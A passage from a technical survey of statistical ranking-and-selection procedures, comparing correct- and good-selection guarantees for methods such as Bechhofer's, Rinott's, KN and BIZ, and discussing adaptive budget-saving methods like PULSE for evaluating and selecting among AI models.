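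The constant c comes from the case of a zero gap. A path with no drift crosses the lower edge first with probability of about ½exp(−c/2), and setting this equal to α/(k − 1) gives c. A positive gap can only reduce this probability. Adding the gap to every round raises the whole path, so if the raised path leaves through the lower edge, the original must have left there too, at the same time or earlier. The bound therefore holds for every positive gap, and summing it over the k − 1 rivals keeps the total error within α.

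The approximation for the crossing probability becomes accurate only as α approaches zero, so Fan and Hong's guarantee is asymptotic. Fan and colleagues later added a version with an exact guarantee for normal data with unknown variances. It finds c numerically and accounts for the error in the first-stage variance estimates. Both 2016 versions allow shared tasks. They measure time as r/V, so the boundary depends on the units of the scores. For a gap of 5 points in the example, the average path crosses the boundary after about 595 rounds if scores run from 0 to 100, but after about 517 if the laboratory records them from 0 to 1.

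### What the missing margin costs

The next table shows when a trailing configuration would drop out if its scores followed the average path. It uses Fan and Hong's boundary and assumes five configurations, 95% confidence and a known standard deviation of 20 points.

| True gap (points) | KN, δ = 5 | KN, δ = 1 | No margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27 | 144 | 22 |
| 10 | 48 | 282 | 97 |
| 5 | 79 | 537 | 432 |
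| 1 | 169 | 1,968 | 13,513 |

When the margin equals the true gap, KN needs about a fifth as many rounds. Its advantage disappears if the user sets the margin too low. For a true gap of 5 points, KN takes 537 rounds with a margin of 1, compared with 432 for the boundary without one. Fan and Hong likewise find that their procedure takes fewer samples than KN++ once δ is less than a fifth of the true gap. (With a margin of 5 points and a true gap of 1, KN finishes in 169 rounds but does not guarantee a correct selection.)

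For large samples and a small α, the number of rounds in a comparison is proportional to 1/Δ² without a margin and to 1/[δ(Δ + δ/2)] for KN++. Rinott's sample size is proportional to 1/δ², regardless of the true gap. Halving an already small margin therefore roughly doubles the sample for KN++ and quadruples it for Rinott's procedure.

Fan and colleagues tested this on systems with evenly spaced means, using a 95% target and a first stage of 10 measurements per system. They repeated each test 1,000 times.

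| Margin for KN++ | 20 systems: samples | Correct | 500 systems: samples | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times the true gap | 264 | 70% | 5,164 | 79% |
| 2 times | 550 | 91% | 5,721 | 97% |
| Equal to it | 1,371 | 100% | 7,217 | 100% |
| Half | 3,247 | 100% | 10,770 | 100% |
| A quarter | 7,045 | 100% | 18,770 | 100% |
| An eighth | 14,700 | 100% | 36,280 | 100% |
| No margin (2016 procedure) | 2,816 | 99% | 9,138 | 99% |

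With 20 systems, a procedure without a margin needs about twice as many samples as one with a perfectly chosen margin, but less than a fifth as many as one with a margin of one-eighth of the true gap. With 500 systems, it needs only 27% more samples than the one with the perfect margin. Most of those systems are so far behind that any sequential procedure eliminates them quickly, and the first stage alone uses 5,000 samples.

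Exponentially distributed scores gave similar results. But the 2016 procedure still uses the Bonferroni inequality, and Fan and colleagues expect BIZ to need fewer samples when there are many systems with equal variances. *Bonferroni-Free and Indifference-Zone-Flexible Sequential Elimination Procedures for Ranking and Selection* (Wang, Wan and Chen, 2024) proposes sequential tests that avoid the inequality and allow a flexible margin.

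### Ties and the stopping tolerance

If two configurations in the example tied for the top, the procedure without a margin would have only about a 2.5% chance of ever separating them. If the tie is among systems below the top, the procedure can run forever only if it first wrongly eliminates the top one, which happens with probability at most α.

The laboratory can stop at any time and keep all the survivors, which include the top system with probability at least 1 − α. To select a single system, it can set a tolerance, ε. Fan and colleagues stop when the boundary divided by the number of rounds has fallen to ε, and pick the survivor with the highest average. In the limit of small α, the selected system is within ε of the top one with probability at least 1 − α.

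Fan and Hong's formula also works in reverse. If the laboratory's budget runs out after 150 rounds, the tolerance is 8.2 points. Bechhofer's design achieves a margin of 5 points with 150 rounds, but only if the laboratory fixes that number in advance.

The tolerance only limits how long the procedure can run and, unlike δ, does not change the boundary, so Fan and colleagues argue that users can set it very low. They tested this with 50 systems, giving KN++ a margin equal to the tolerance. When the means were spread out, reducing both to a fifth of the true gap raised the average total from 3,119 samples to 3,615 for their procedure, and from 2,002 to 12,540 for KN++. The total for Rinott's procedure rose from about 60,000 to 1.5 million.

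A low tolerance can still require many samples when systems tie. In the same test with the slippage configuration, their procedure's average rose from 47,810 samples to 88,570. In the running example, a tied pair would usually run until round 432 with a tolerance of 5 points and 13,513 with a tolerance of 1, while KN's triangle with a margin of 1 closes after about 5,900 rounds. Branke and colleagues had the same problem with Bayesian stopping rules. When they drew the means at random, the top two were often so close that a rule with no margin took too many samples.

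Fan and colleagues also applied their procedure to a simulated emergency service with four ambulances and nine possible bases. They compared the share of calls answered within eight minutes across 495 ways of placing the ambulances. They argue that no difference is small enough to ignore when lives are at stake, so the ideal margin would be zero.

The best placement answered 81.89% of calls in time and the runner-up 81.62%. At 99% confidence, the procedure with no margin or tolerance took an average of 20,970 samples and picked the best placement in all 1,000 runs. KN++ with a margin of one percentage point took 7,943 samples but picked the best placement in 93% of runs, and its other picks were all within the margin. With a margin of 0.1 percentage points, KN++ picked the best placement in every run but took 110,700 samples.

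## What is guaranteed when contenders are close (1962–2021)

In the ambulance example, the best placement's lead was too small for the correct-selection guarantee to apply to KN++ with a one-point margin. Even so, every pick would have been acceptable to a user who did not mind a one-point difference. Whether a procedure reliably makes acceptable picks in such cases depends on how it works, and for several widely used procedures, nobody has proved that it does.

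The same thing happens in the running example. Suppose the five true means are 45, 44, 40, 40 and 40, and the laboratory measures each configuration 150 times, the number Bechhofer's formula gives for a margin of 5 points. It picks the most dangerous configuration only about 66% of the time, but it picks one of the top two, whose true means are only a point apart, about 99% of the time.

### The case for good selection

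A good selection is a pick whose true mean lies within δ of the top system's. Writing K for the system that the procedure picks, the good-selection guarantee is

P(μ_K > μₖ − δ) ≥ 1 − α for all possible true means

In the preference zone, the top system is the only good one, so a procedure that guarantees good selection also guarantees correct selection there. In a 2018 manuscript that led to a 2021 journal article, Eckman and Henderson argue that designers should aim for good selection and treat correct selection mainly as a step towards proving it.

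Their main objection to the correct-selection guarantee is that users cannot tell whether it applies to their problem, since they usually cannot put a lower limit on the top system's lead. A lead smaller than δ also becomes more likely as the number of systems grows. If the true means of the configurations came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, the top one would lead by less than 5 points in 48% of cases with five configurations and 74% with 100. Small leads are even more likely when a search algorithm has supplied the candidates, since a successful search tends to return nearly equal systems.

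Eckman and Henderson also cite Parnes and Srinivasan (1986), who thought the correct-selection guarantee would be useful only if the user is almost certain beforehand that the top system leads by δ, or if large errors are unlikely when it does not. Both conditions involve beliefs about the true means, and a Bayesian procedure may better serve a user who has such beliefs.

The two guarantees also give δ different meanings. For good selection, δ is the largest loss the user will accept, while for correct selection it determines which problems the guarantee covers. Correct selection therefore gives the user a reason to set δ too low. Suppose the laboratory does not care about differences below 5 points but worries that the top two configurations may be closer than that. It could reduce δ to 1 point to enlarge the preference zone. Bechhofer's design would then take 18,670 measurements instead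 of 750 to detect differences that the laboratory considers unimportant, and the top two could still be less than a point apart.

Some researchers define a good system by its rank, for example as one of the best ten. Eckman and Henderson prefer a margin because it is in the units of the score. Rank doesn't show the size of the gap, since the second-ranked configuration could be 1 point behind the top one or 30.

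### Why Bechhofer's pick is always within the margin

The laboratory could have left δ at 5 points, because Bechhofer's procedure already has the good-selection guarantee. Kim and Nelson show this using multiple comparisons with the best, a method that gives a confidence interval for each system's distance from the best of the others. With probability at least 1 − α, all the intervals contain the true distances.

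Let w = hσ√(2/n), the allowance in Gupta's rule, and consider the event

X̄ᵢ − X̄ₖ − (μᵢ − μₖ) < w for every i < k

Dividing by σ√(2/n) turns this into Zᵢ < h for every rival, which has probability 1 − α by the definition of h. This condition doesn't involve the true means, so its probability is the same in both zones.

For each system i, let Gᵢ be its true mean minus the highest true mean among the others, and let Lᵢ be the same difference between sample means. Whenever the event occurs, every system satisfies

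min{0, Lᵢ − w} ≤ Gᵢ ≤ max{0, Lᵢ + w}

For a rival, Gᵢ = μᵢ − μₖ, which is never positive, so the upper limit holds automatically. The event gives Gᵢ > X̄ᵢ − X̄ₖ − w. Since X̄ₖ is no higher than the highest sample mean other than X̄ᵢ, Gᵢ > Lᵢ − w, so the lower limit holds too.

For the top system, Gₖ is never negative, so the lower limit holds. Let j be the rival with the highest sample mean. Under the event, Gₖ ≤ μₖ − μⱼ < X̄ₖ − X̄ⱼ + w = Lₖ + w, so the upper limit holds too.

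The procedure picks the system with the highest sample mean, so that system's L is at least zero and its lower limit is at least −w. Bechhofer's sample size makes w no larger than δ. Therefore, whatever the true means are, the picked system's true mean is less than δ below the highest one with probability at least 1 − α.

The intervals require no extra measurements. Suppose each configuration has been measured 150 times and the sample means are those used earlier to illustrate Gupta's rule. The allowance w is 5.0 points.

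| Configuration | Sample mean | Distance from best of the others | Interval for the true distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 44 | +3 | −2 to 8 |
| D | 41 | −3 | −8 to 2 |
| B | 38 | −6 | −11 to 0 |
| C | 36 | −8 | −13 to 0 |
| A | 31 | −13 | −18 to 0 |

Only D and E have intervals that extend above zero, and Gupta's rule keeps the same two configurations. The laboratory picks E, which according to its interval is at most 2 points behind the top configuration, a tighter bound than the margin of 5. Fabian's stronger guarantee of 1962 has the same form. He subtracted the observed lead from the margin, here 5 − 3 = 2, and showed that the picked system is within that difference of the best one, with the same confidence.

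### Why independent averages are enough

Rinott's procedure uses different sample sizes for different systems, but it too has a simple proof. Eckman and Henderson compare the true means with a second set, in which they lower the mean of every good system except the best to exactly δ below the best mean. If δ is 5 and the true means are 45, 43, 42, 38 and 30, the second set is 45, 40, 40, 38 and 30. The second set lies in the preference zone, so the correct-selection guarantee applies to it.

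Let Yᵢ be the final average of system i. A good selection is certain if the top system's average is higher than that of every bad system, meaning one at least δ behind. Therefore

P(good selection) ≥ P(Yₖ > Yᵢ for every bad i)
= P*(Yₖ > Yᵢ for every bad i)
≥ P*(Yₖ > Yᵢ for every i < k) ≥ 1 − α

where P* is the probability under the second set of means. The second line is an equality because the top system and the bad ones have the same true means in both sets. If the averages are independent, changing the means of the other systems has no effect on them.

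Raising the top system from 45 to 48 would also have produced a set in the preference zone. But that would have increased its lead over the bad systems, so the probabilities in the first two lines would no longer be equal.

In Rinott's procedure, each configuration's average depends only on its own scores, and its sample size depends only on its own variance estimate. The averages are therefore independent, and the proof applies. The proof also covers Dudewicz and Dalal's weighted means and, with some extra work to handle ties, Sobel and Huyett's procedure for success-or-failure scores. It doesn't require full independence. Guiard (1996) required only that changing one configuration's true mean leave the joint distribution of the other averages unchanged, which some procedures satisfy even when all configurations get the same tasks.

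### A rule that selects correctly but not well

A procedure with the correct-selection guarantee does not always guarantee a good selection, even though having several good systems ought to make it easier to pick one. Eckman and Henderson showed this by constructing an artificial procedure for three or more systems with a known common variance.

1. Choose a number r above a certain minimum (1.28 for five systems).
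2. Take n = ⌈2(h + r)²σ²/δ²⌉ measurements of each system, where h is Bechhofer's constant.
3. If the highest sample mean leads the second-highest by more than rσ√(2/n), pick the leader.
4. Otherwise, pick at random from all the systems except the leading two.

In the preference zone, the larger sample ensures that, with probability at least 1 − α, the top system's sample mean exceeds every other system's by more than the lead required in step 3. The correct-selection guarantee therefore still holds.

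With r = 2, the laboratory would take 554 measurements of each configuration and require a lead of 2.4 points. Suppose two configurations tie at 45 and the other three are at 20. The sample means of the top two differ by less than 2.4 points in about 95% of runs, and in those runs the procedure picks a configuration 25 points below the top. Larger values of r and larger gaps bring the rate of bad selections arbitrarily close to 100%.

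Nobody would use this procedure, but it shows that the correct-selection guarantee does not by itself imply the good-selection guarantee. Designers therefore have to prove the good-selection guarantee from how their own procedure works.

### Why elimination complicates the proof

That is much harder for procedures that drop systems along the way. Suppose the true means are 45 for E, 41 for D and 38 for B. With a margin δ of 5 points, D is a good system and B is not. If all three stay in until the end, B has to beat E, which is 7 points ahead, to be picked. With elimination, D may knock out E after a lucky run, and then B has to beat only D, which is 3 points ahead. *Fully Sequential Ranking and Selection Procedures with PAC Guarantee* (Zhong and Hong, 2018) identifies this sequence as the main reason the proofs fail. The usual elimination rules limit how often a rival at least δ behind can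 knock out the top system, but not how often a closer one can.

The proof for independent averages fails here because its equality no longer holds. Lowering D's true mean changes when D drops out and which systems it eliminates before then, and therefore how many measurements the others receive. An eliminated system also has no final average to compare.

Hayter (1994) proposed the condition that raising one system's true mean must never make any other system more likely to be picked. Together with the correct-selection guarantee, this condition ensures a good selection with probability at least 1 − α. Starting from any set of true means, one can lower the good systems other than the top one to δ behind it, one at a time. Under Hayter's condition, no step makes a good selection more likely. The last step reaches the preference zone, where the probability of a good selection is at least 1 −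 α, so it must have been at least that high at the start.

Hayter also gave a simple example of a seemingly sensible procedure that fails the condition. It measures three systems n₀ times each, drops the one with the lowest sample mean, measures the other two n₁ more times each and picks the one with the higher overall average.

Suppose the true means are 45, 40 and 20, with a standard deviation of 20, n₀ = 20 and n₁ = 10,000. The worst system nearly always drops out in the first stage, and the second stage is so large that the better of the two survivors almost always wins, so the procedure picks the best system almost every time. If the worst system's mean rises from 20 to 39, the best system has the lowest first-stage average in about 8% of runs, and the second-best system goes on to win those runs. The second-best system's chance of being picked therefore rises from almost nothing to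 about 8%, while the worst system still has almost no chance.

Eckman and Henderson think NSGS might similarly violate the condition if its screening step were given most of the allowed error. They show that a weaker condition is also sufficient, which is that improving one system must not make any system worse than it more likely to be picked. Hayter's example does not show that this condition fails, because the system that became more likely to be picked was better than the one that improved. But the weaker condition is just as hard to verify for a sequential procedure.

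### The status of the Kim–Nelson procedure

Kim and Nelson's 2001 paper included a proof that KN has the good-selection guarantee, and the 2006 paper by Pichitlamken, Nelson and Hong included one for their own procedure. Eckman and Henderson state that both proofs are incorrect. The claims may still be true, and Eckman and Henderson list the question as open for KN and for Paulson's procedure. Nobody appears to have published a corrected proof or a counterexample since then, so the question is probably still open. The correct-selection guarantee for KN is not in dispute.

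Experiments suggest that KN makes good selections. Ma and Henderson (2017), in *An Efficient Fully Sequential Selection Procedure Guaranteeing Probably Approximately Correct Selection*, tested it on problems with up to 10,000 systems with randomly drawn true means. Many systems were close to the best one and others were just outside the margin, so a close rival could have eliminated the best and then lost to a bad system. KN's rate of good selection was still 100% to three decimal places on all these problems, and BIZ's was at least 99.8%. But both procedures tend to exceed their targets, which may hide a weakness that would appear in a less favourable case. A laboratory can take some comfort from these results, but they don't prove that KN makes a good selection at least 95% of the time.

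The missing proof for BIZ is connected with its elimination step. In 1968, Bechhofer, Kiefer and Sobel published a procedure that, like BIZ, computes each system's probability of being the best as if the true means were in the slippage configuration. It stops when the largest probability reaches 1 − α, and it never eliminates a system. Sievers (1972) and Chiu (1977) proved that this procedure has the good-selection guarantee when the systems have a known common variance.

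### Sequential procedures with a proof

One way to get a proof is to make elimination harder. Zhong and Hong modified Paulson's procedure so that a system drops out in round r only when its running total falls behind another's by more than a + (δ − λ)r, where Paulson's limit is a − λr with the same constant a. Because the new limit grows with r, elimination isn't guaranteed to leave a single system. The procedure therefore stops in the first round after a/λ and picks the survivor with the highest average.

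The proof treats good and bad rivals separately. A good rival can eliminate the top system only if its total is ahead by more than a + (δ − λ)r. Subtracting δ − λ from this lead every round leaves a quantity that drifts downwards by at least δ − λ per round, even if the two systems tie, so the crossing bound limits the chance of this error to α/(k − 1). For a bad rival, Paulson's original calculation gives the same limit and also covers the case where the rival is ahead of the top system at the end. Summing over the k − 1 rivals gives a total chance of error of at most α. *Distributionally Robust Selection of the Best* (2019) uses a similar argument for a different elimination procedure, bounding both the chance that a close rival eliminates the best alternative and the chance that the best fails to eliminate a bad one.

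The wider limits require more measurements. With σ = 20 and λ = δ/2, a configuration 20 points behind drops out in round 41 on the average path instead of round 32. One 5 points behind stays until the procedure ends in round 281, instead of dropping out in round 94. If the five sample means stayed at 25, 37, 28, 41 and 45, the total would rise from 351 measurements to 780. Bechhofer's design has the same guarantee with 750, so in this case the laboratory would gain nothing by sampling sequentially.

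Zhong and Hong consider the loss acceptable when there are many systems, because most are then far behind and drop out almost as early as before. Eckman and Henderson, however, call similar modifications from the early 1980s excessively conservative.

Ma and Henderson avoid elimination altogether. Their envelope procedure assumes known variances and keeps an upper and a lower confidence limit for every system:

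X̄ᵢ ± ησᵢ/√nᵢ

Here nᵢ is the number of measurements of system i so far. The constant η is large enough for the limits to hold throughout the run, and is about 3.5 for five systems at 95% confidence. The procedure stops and picks the leader when the leader's lower limit is no more than δ below the highest upper limit among the others.

With probability at least 1 − α, the top system's upper limit never falls below its true mean and no other system's lower limit rises above its own. If the procedure then picks some system K other than the top one,

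μ_K ≥ (lower limit of K) ≥ (upper limit of k) − δ ≥ μₖ − δ

so the selection is good. (This definition includes a system exactly δ behind, which Eckman and Henderson count as bad.)

The argument does not depend on how the laboratory divides its measurements between systems. Ma and Henderson use a rule that gives each new batch to the leader and its strongest competitors, so weak systems receive few measurements, though they never formally drop out. The table shows average total samples, in millions, for 10,000 systems at 95% confidence.

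| True means | KN | BIZ | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippage configuration | 50.2 | 25.5 | 38.5 |
| Random, standard deviation 2δ | 8.2 | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| Random, standard deviation 5δ | 3.5 | 2.2 | 0.5 |

A proven guarantee therefore need not require more samples than an unproven one, although the envelope procedure took slightly more than KN in the slippage configuration with only 100 systems. Close contenders also require many measurements. If two configurations in the running example tied for the top, each would need about 780 measurements before the limits were narrow enough to stop, compared with 150 under Bechhofer's design.

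The envelope procedure made a good selection in every test, so its limits are wider than necessary. When Ma and Henderson adjusted all three procedures until each was right 95% of the time in a slippage configuration with 100 systems, the envelope procedure needed 150,000 samples, BIZ 219,000 and KN 306,000. A user could not make this adjustment, because it requires knowing how often the procedure is right.

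The next table summarises the position for the main procedures. "Open" means that there is neither an accepted proof nor a known counterexample.

| Procedure | Correct selection | Good selection |
|---|---|---|
| Bechhofer (1954) | Proved | Proved |
| Sobel and Huyett (1957), success-or-failure scores | Proved | Proved |
| Paulson (1964) | Proved | Open |
| Bechhofer, Kiefer and Sobel (1968) | Proved | Proved |
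| Dudewicz and Dalal (1975) | Proved | Proved |
| Rinott (1978) | Proved | Proved |
| NSGS (2001) | Proved | Unclear; may violate Hayter's condition |
| KN (2001) | Proved | Open; published proof incorrect |
| Pichitlamken, Nelson and Hong (2006) | Proved | Open; published proof incorrect |
| BIZ (2014) | Proved for known variances | Open |
| Fan, Hong and Nelson (2016), with a tolerance | In the limit of small α, if the lead exceeds the tolerance | In the limit of small α |
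| Envelope procedure, Ma and Henderson | Proved for known variances | Proved for known variances |
| Widened Paulson procedure, Zhong and Hong | Proved | Proved |

A laboratory that has to estimate its variances and wants a proven guarantee for close contenders can use Rinott's procedure, though it requires larger samples. Zhong and Hong also extend their procedure to unknown and unequal variances and allow shared tasks. Some more recent work, such as the sequential tests that Wang and colleagues proposed, guarantees correct selection rather than good selection.

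### The same guarantee in bandit research

Best-arm identification researchers have long studied good selection under the name "probably approximately correct" selection, which means that, with probability at least 1 − α, the procedure picks a system within δ of the best. "Probably" refers to the confidence, 1 − α, and "approximately" to the margin, δ.

They usually assume that scores have known limits, not that scores are normally distributed. Eckman and Henderson illustrate the approach with an algorithm by Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour, who called it "Naive". For scores between 0 and 1, it takes n = (2/δ²) ln(2k/α) measurements of each system and picks the one with the highest average. A bad system can finish ahead of the top one only if its average is at least δ/2 too high or the top system's is at least δ/2 too low. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error in an average of bounded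 scores, shows that each of these errors has probability at most exp(−nδ²/2), which equals α/(2k) at this sample size. Adding both probabilities for every rival shows that the chance of picking a bad system is less than α.

In the running example, 5 points out of 100 is a margin of 0.05, and the formula gives 4,239 measurements of each configuration. That is 28 times Bechhofer's figure, but the laboratory does not need to know the standard deviation or assume that its averages are normally distributed.

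### How bad the remaining cases can be

With a margin of 5 points and 95% confidence, a procedure may pick a configuration more than 5 points behind the best in up to 5% of runs. The good-selection guarantee does not limit how far behind that configuration can be, so a procedure whose bad picks are all 6 points behind can have the same guarantee as one whose bad picks are all 40 points behind.

For some procedures, the laboratory can calculate the risk. With 150 measurements of each configuration and σ = 20, a configuration that is truly 10 points behind the top one finishes ahead of it about once in 130,000 comparisons, so Bechhofer's procedure hardly ever makes an error that large. Eckman and Henderson expect that when procedures in general fail, they will mostly pick systems that are only slightly bad. But they note that this is much like assuming that a procedure with the correct-selection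 guarantee will also make good selections in the indifference zone, and they leave the question open.

A guarantee on the average loss would address the size of the errors directly. The loss, also called the opportunity cost, is the amount by which the picked system's true mean falls short of the top system's. By Markov's inequality,

P(good selection) ≥ 1 − (expected loss)/δ

An expected loss of at most 0.25 points would therefore ensure at least a 95% probability of good selection at a margin of 5 points. This target is demanding, because a procedure that picks a system 5 points behind the best in 5% of runs meets it only by picking the best system in every other run. To meet the same target, a procedure could pick a system 25 points behind in at most 1% of runs.

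Researchers have mostly studied expected loss in a Bayesian setting. Eckman and Henderson (2022) examine sequential procedures that repeatedly recompute either the expected loss or the probability of good selection from the scores so far. The guarantee averages over a prior distribution of true means, so it does not bound the expected loss for every set of true means.

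## Selecting among AI models by adaptive evaluation (2024–2026)

Researchers who select among AI models mostly use methods from best-arm identification. No published study appears to have applied Bechhofer's, Rinott's or Kim and Nelson's procedure to AI systems. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) come close in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, which also aims for a stated confidence, but they build their own procedure and cite Kim and Nelson only as background.

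Researchers developed these methods mainly because evaluating AI models is expensive. Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026), in *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*, cite costs of up to $2,829 for a single evaluation on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, and roughly $40,000 for evaluating nine models across nine benchmarks. Both figures cover one run of each task, but a model whose answers vary needs several runs.

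Most of the new methods fix a budget and try to find the best model within it. A benchmark's results form a table with one row per model and one column per task, and an adaptive method fills in only some of the cells. In *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2024) choose cells with the aim of finding the best model. Since models often succeed and fail on the same tasks, the filled cells also help predict the empty ones. But these predictions can be too high for one model and too low for another. PULSE, a method from Tolochinsky and colleagues, uses such predictions and corrects their errors.

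### How PULSE works

PULSE scores every attempt as a success or a failure, and a model's true mean is its success rate over the whole benchmark. The user sets the total number of attempts. PULSE tries every model on one batch of tasks, then repeatedly picks the model with the highest value of

(estimated success rate) + √(a / number of tasks tried)

and gives it a batch of tasks it hasn't tried. The second term shrinks as a model completes more tasks, so the rule favours models that either do well or have had little testing. The constant a sets the balance between the two.

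After 20 measurements each, configurations A to E average 25, 37, 28, 41 and 45 points. With the scores divided by 100 and a = 1, E's value is 0.67, D's is 0.63 and A's is 0.47, so PULSE measures E next. If the averages stayed the same, D would overtake E once E had 30 measurements. A would get no more until E had about 1,800, so in practice PULSE stops measuring A, although it never formally eliminates it.

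PULSE predicts the empty cells by giving each model and each task a short list of numbers and calculating the chance of success from how well the two lists match. It estimates the tasks' numbers from older models' results and keeps them fixed, but refits the new models' numbers as their scores arrive.

The correction works as follows. Suppose the benchmark has N tasks and a model has not yet tried u of them. PULSE draws one of the u tasks at random, observes the score s and compares it with the predicted score p. Its estimate of the success rate is

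(1/N) × [successes so far + λ × (predicted successes on the u untried tasks) + u × (s − λp)]

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the predictions get. The task that PULSE draws stands in for all u untried tasks, so the error in its prediction counts u times.

Suppose a model has passed 40 of the first 100 tasks in a benchmark of 1,000. It would pass 360 of the other 900, but the predicted number is 450. With λ = 1 and no correction, the estimate is 49%, although the true rate is 40%. Averaged over all the tasks that PULSE might draw, the correction is 360 − 450 = −90 successes, which brings the estimate to 40%. The estimate from a single draw can be far off, so PULSE averages the estimates from all its steps, and in the experiments it draws 64 tasks at a time.

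Good predictions reduce the variance of the estimate. If predicted and actual scores on the untried tasks have correlation ρ, the best λ multiplies the variance by at most 1 − ρ², so a correlation of 0.7 cuts it by about half. PULSE can only approximate the best λ because it must set λ before the new score is available. When the predictions are useless, λ should move towards zero, so that the method relies only on the observed scores.

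### What PULSE achieved

Tolochinsky and colleagues tested PULSE on recorded scores from six benchmarks, grouped into two sets of about 12,000 and 9,500 questions. They trained the predictions on the older half of 4,400 models and searched for the best of the 2,200 newer ones. They also made harder and easier versions with 1,000 models, in which the best model led the runner-up by about 1, 2 or 3 percentage points. They ran each method 500 times with a budget of 540,800 attempts, about 2% of the model-question pairs in the larger set.

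PULSE needed up to 46% fewer attempts than UCB-E to pick the best model in 95% of runs. UCB-E uses the same rule for choosing the next model but makes no predictions. A third method treated the predicted scores as real ones, without correcting them, and did worst throughout, so the correction matters more than the predictions.

A user can't tell when PULSE has reached a 95% chance of success, because that requires knowing which model is best. Tolochinsky and colleagues knew this from their complete table. They also prove a lower bound on the chance of success, but it depends on the true gaps between the models and is too weak to help with a problem this large. With 1,000 models and 540,800 attempts, the bound is below zero even if the predictions are perfect and the gaps are as large as possible, so the evidence for PULSE comes from the experiments.

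PULSE also has no margin. It assumes that one model is strictly the best, and the experiments count any other pick as a failure, however close. As the best model's lead shrinks, the budget that the proof requires grows without limit, the same problem that led Bechhofer to introduce a margin. A laboratory that used PULSE to look for the most dangerous configuration would get a pick within its budget, but would not know how large a lead the search could reliably detect.

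### Allocating human effort and deciding when to stop

Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, use adaptive sampling to save human graders' time, and test it on machine translation. One of their rules picks the next model with probability proportional to 1/rank. With five models, the current leader gets 44% of new evaluations and the last-placed model gets 9%. They prove that, if all models' scores have the same variance, this rule is optimal for a measure of ranking accuracy that gives most weight to the top places. Real scores in their data violate this assumption, and they offer a second rule that uses each model's own variance and the gaps between models' average scores.

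Unlike methods with a fixed budget, the one in *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) determines when to stop testing. The user sets a rate that converts evaluation cost into points of score, much as Chick, Li and Hong proposed for ranking and selection in general. Each configuration then gets an index, which is the score an alternative would need to offer to make further testing of that configuration no longer worth the cost. The index is higher if the configuration looks good, has an uncertain score or is cheap to run. The method tests whichever configuration has the highest index and stops when that configuration has already completed every task.

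In experiments with recorded answers, the method typically stopped at 1–10% of the cost of a full evaluation. One benchmark had 122 configurations. If all cost the same to test, fully evaluating one would take 0.8% of the full cost, so a stop near 1% would leave very little testing for the other 121. Xie and colleagues chose their conversion rate after trying several on the same benchmarks, so the method may not do as well on a new one.

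They prove that their allocation and stopping rules are the best on average, given a prior distribution and normally distributed scores, but note that this does not guarantee finding the best configuration on a particular benchmark. When they have to recommend a configuration early, they subtract one standard deviation from each estimated score, which favours well-tested configurations. A laboratory looking for hazards might prefer to add it, since a little-tested configuration could be the most dangerous.

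### What counts as one observation

The classical formulas count independent draws from a large pool of tasks, whereas many AI evaluations run a model several times on a small set of tasks. In the running example, the variance of a score is 20², or 400. Suppose that 300 of this comes from differences between tasks and 100 from differences between runs of the same task. With t tasks and r runs of each, the average score has variance

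300/t + 100/(tr)

This is 2.7 for 150 tasks with one run each and 20.7 for 15 tasks with ten runs each, so the 150 runs in the second design are equivalent to only about 19 independent measurements. If each of the five configurations had its own 15 tasks, the margin at 95% confidence would be about 14 points instead of 5, and even unlimited repeats of those tasks would hardly reduce it.

Giving every configuration the same tasks may solve much of this problem. Zouhar and colleagues treat a score as the sum of the model's quality, the task's difficulty and noise. If this is right, difficulty cancels when two configurations attempt the same tasks, and repeated runs are as useful as new tasks. But web search may help with some tasks and not others, and such differences neither cancel nor average out over repeated runs.

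Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, show how large this effect can be. They compared 20 prompts on three small language models, using the benchmarks GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects). They drew five random subsets of each benchmark and tested all 20 prompts on the same tasks within each subset. The table shows the results for subsets of 200 tasks.

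| Model | Benchmark | Average rank correlation between subsets | Different top prompts in five subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | GSM8K | 0.88 | 3 |
| Mistral | MMLU | 0.60 | 5 |
| Phi | GSM8K | 0.91 | 3 |
| Phi | MMLU | 0.82 | 3 |
| Qwen | GSM8K | 0.67 | 3 |
| Qwen | MMLU | 0.86 | 4 |

The overall rankings often agreed well, but the top prompt kept changing. Du and colleagues had the models always choose the most likely next word, so repeated runs should give the same answers. Since the prompts were also compared on the same tasks, the changes must come almost entirely from some prompts suiting some tasks better than others.

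These results are unsurprising given Bechhofer's formula. With 20 prompts and 200 independent attempts at each, the formula gives a margin of about 13 percentage points at 95% confidence, assuming the largest variance a success-or-failure score can have. Testing every prompt on the same tasks would reduce that margin, but Du and colleagues note that prompts often differ only slightly.

The paper proposes subtracting a penalty for variability from each prompt's average before choosing. It reports that on GSM8K this always matches or improves on the plain average, but its results show the penalized version doing worse in two of nine settings. Every difference on GSM8K is also smaller than the standard deviation of the plain average's results across subsets, so the evidence for the penalty is weak.

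### Finite benchmarks

For 1,000 models, a margin of 2 percentage points and 95% confidence, Bechhofer's formula requires more than 15,000 attempts by each model. The larger of the two benchmark sets in the PULSE experiments has only about 12,000 questions. The formula requires more than that because it assumes an unlimited pool of questions, so some uncertainty remains however many are sampled. If the user cares only about those 12,000 questions and each has one recorded answer, scoring them all gives the exact result.

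Sampling without replacement therefore needs fewer measurements. If the laboratory draws n of N tasks, the part of the variance that comes from differences between tasks is multiplied by about 1 − n/N. With a pool of 200 tasks and the variances above, 96 measurements of each configuration give the same precision as 150 from an unlimited pool.

This saving applies only if the user wants the average over those 200 tasks. If the tasks are a sample of the harmful things people might ask a model to do, the laboratory still needs 150. Scores also vary between runs, so after one run of all 200 tasks, the difference between two configurations' averages would still have a standard deviation of 1 point. PULSE's experiments leave out this variation because they use one recorded score for each model and task.

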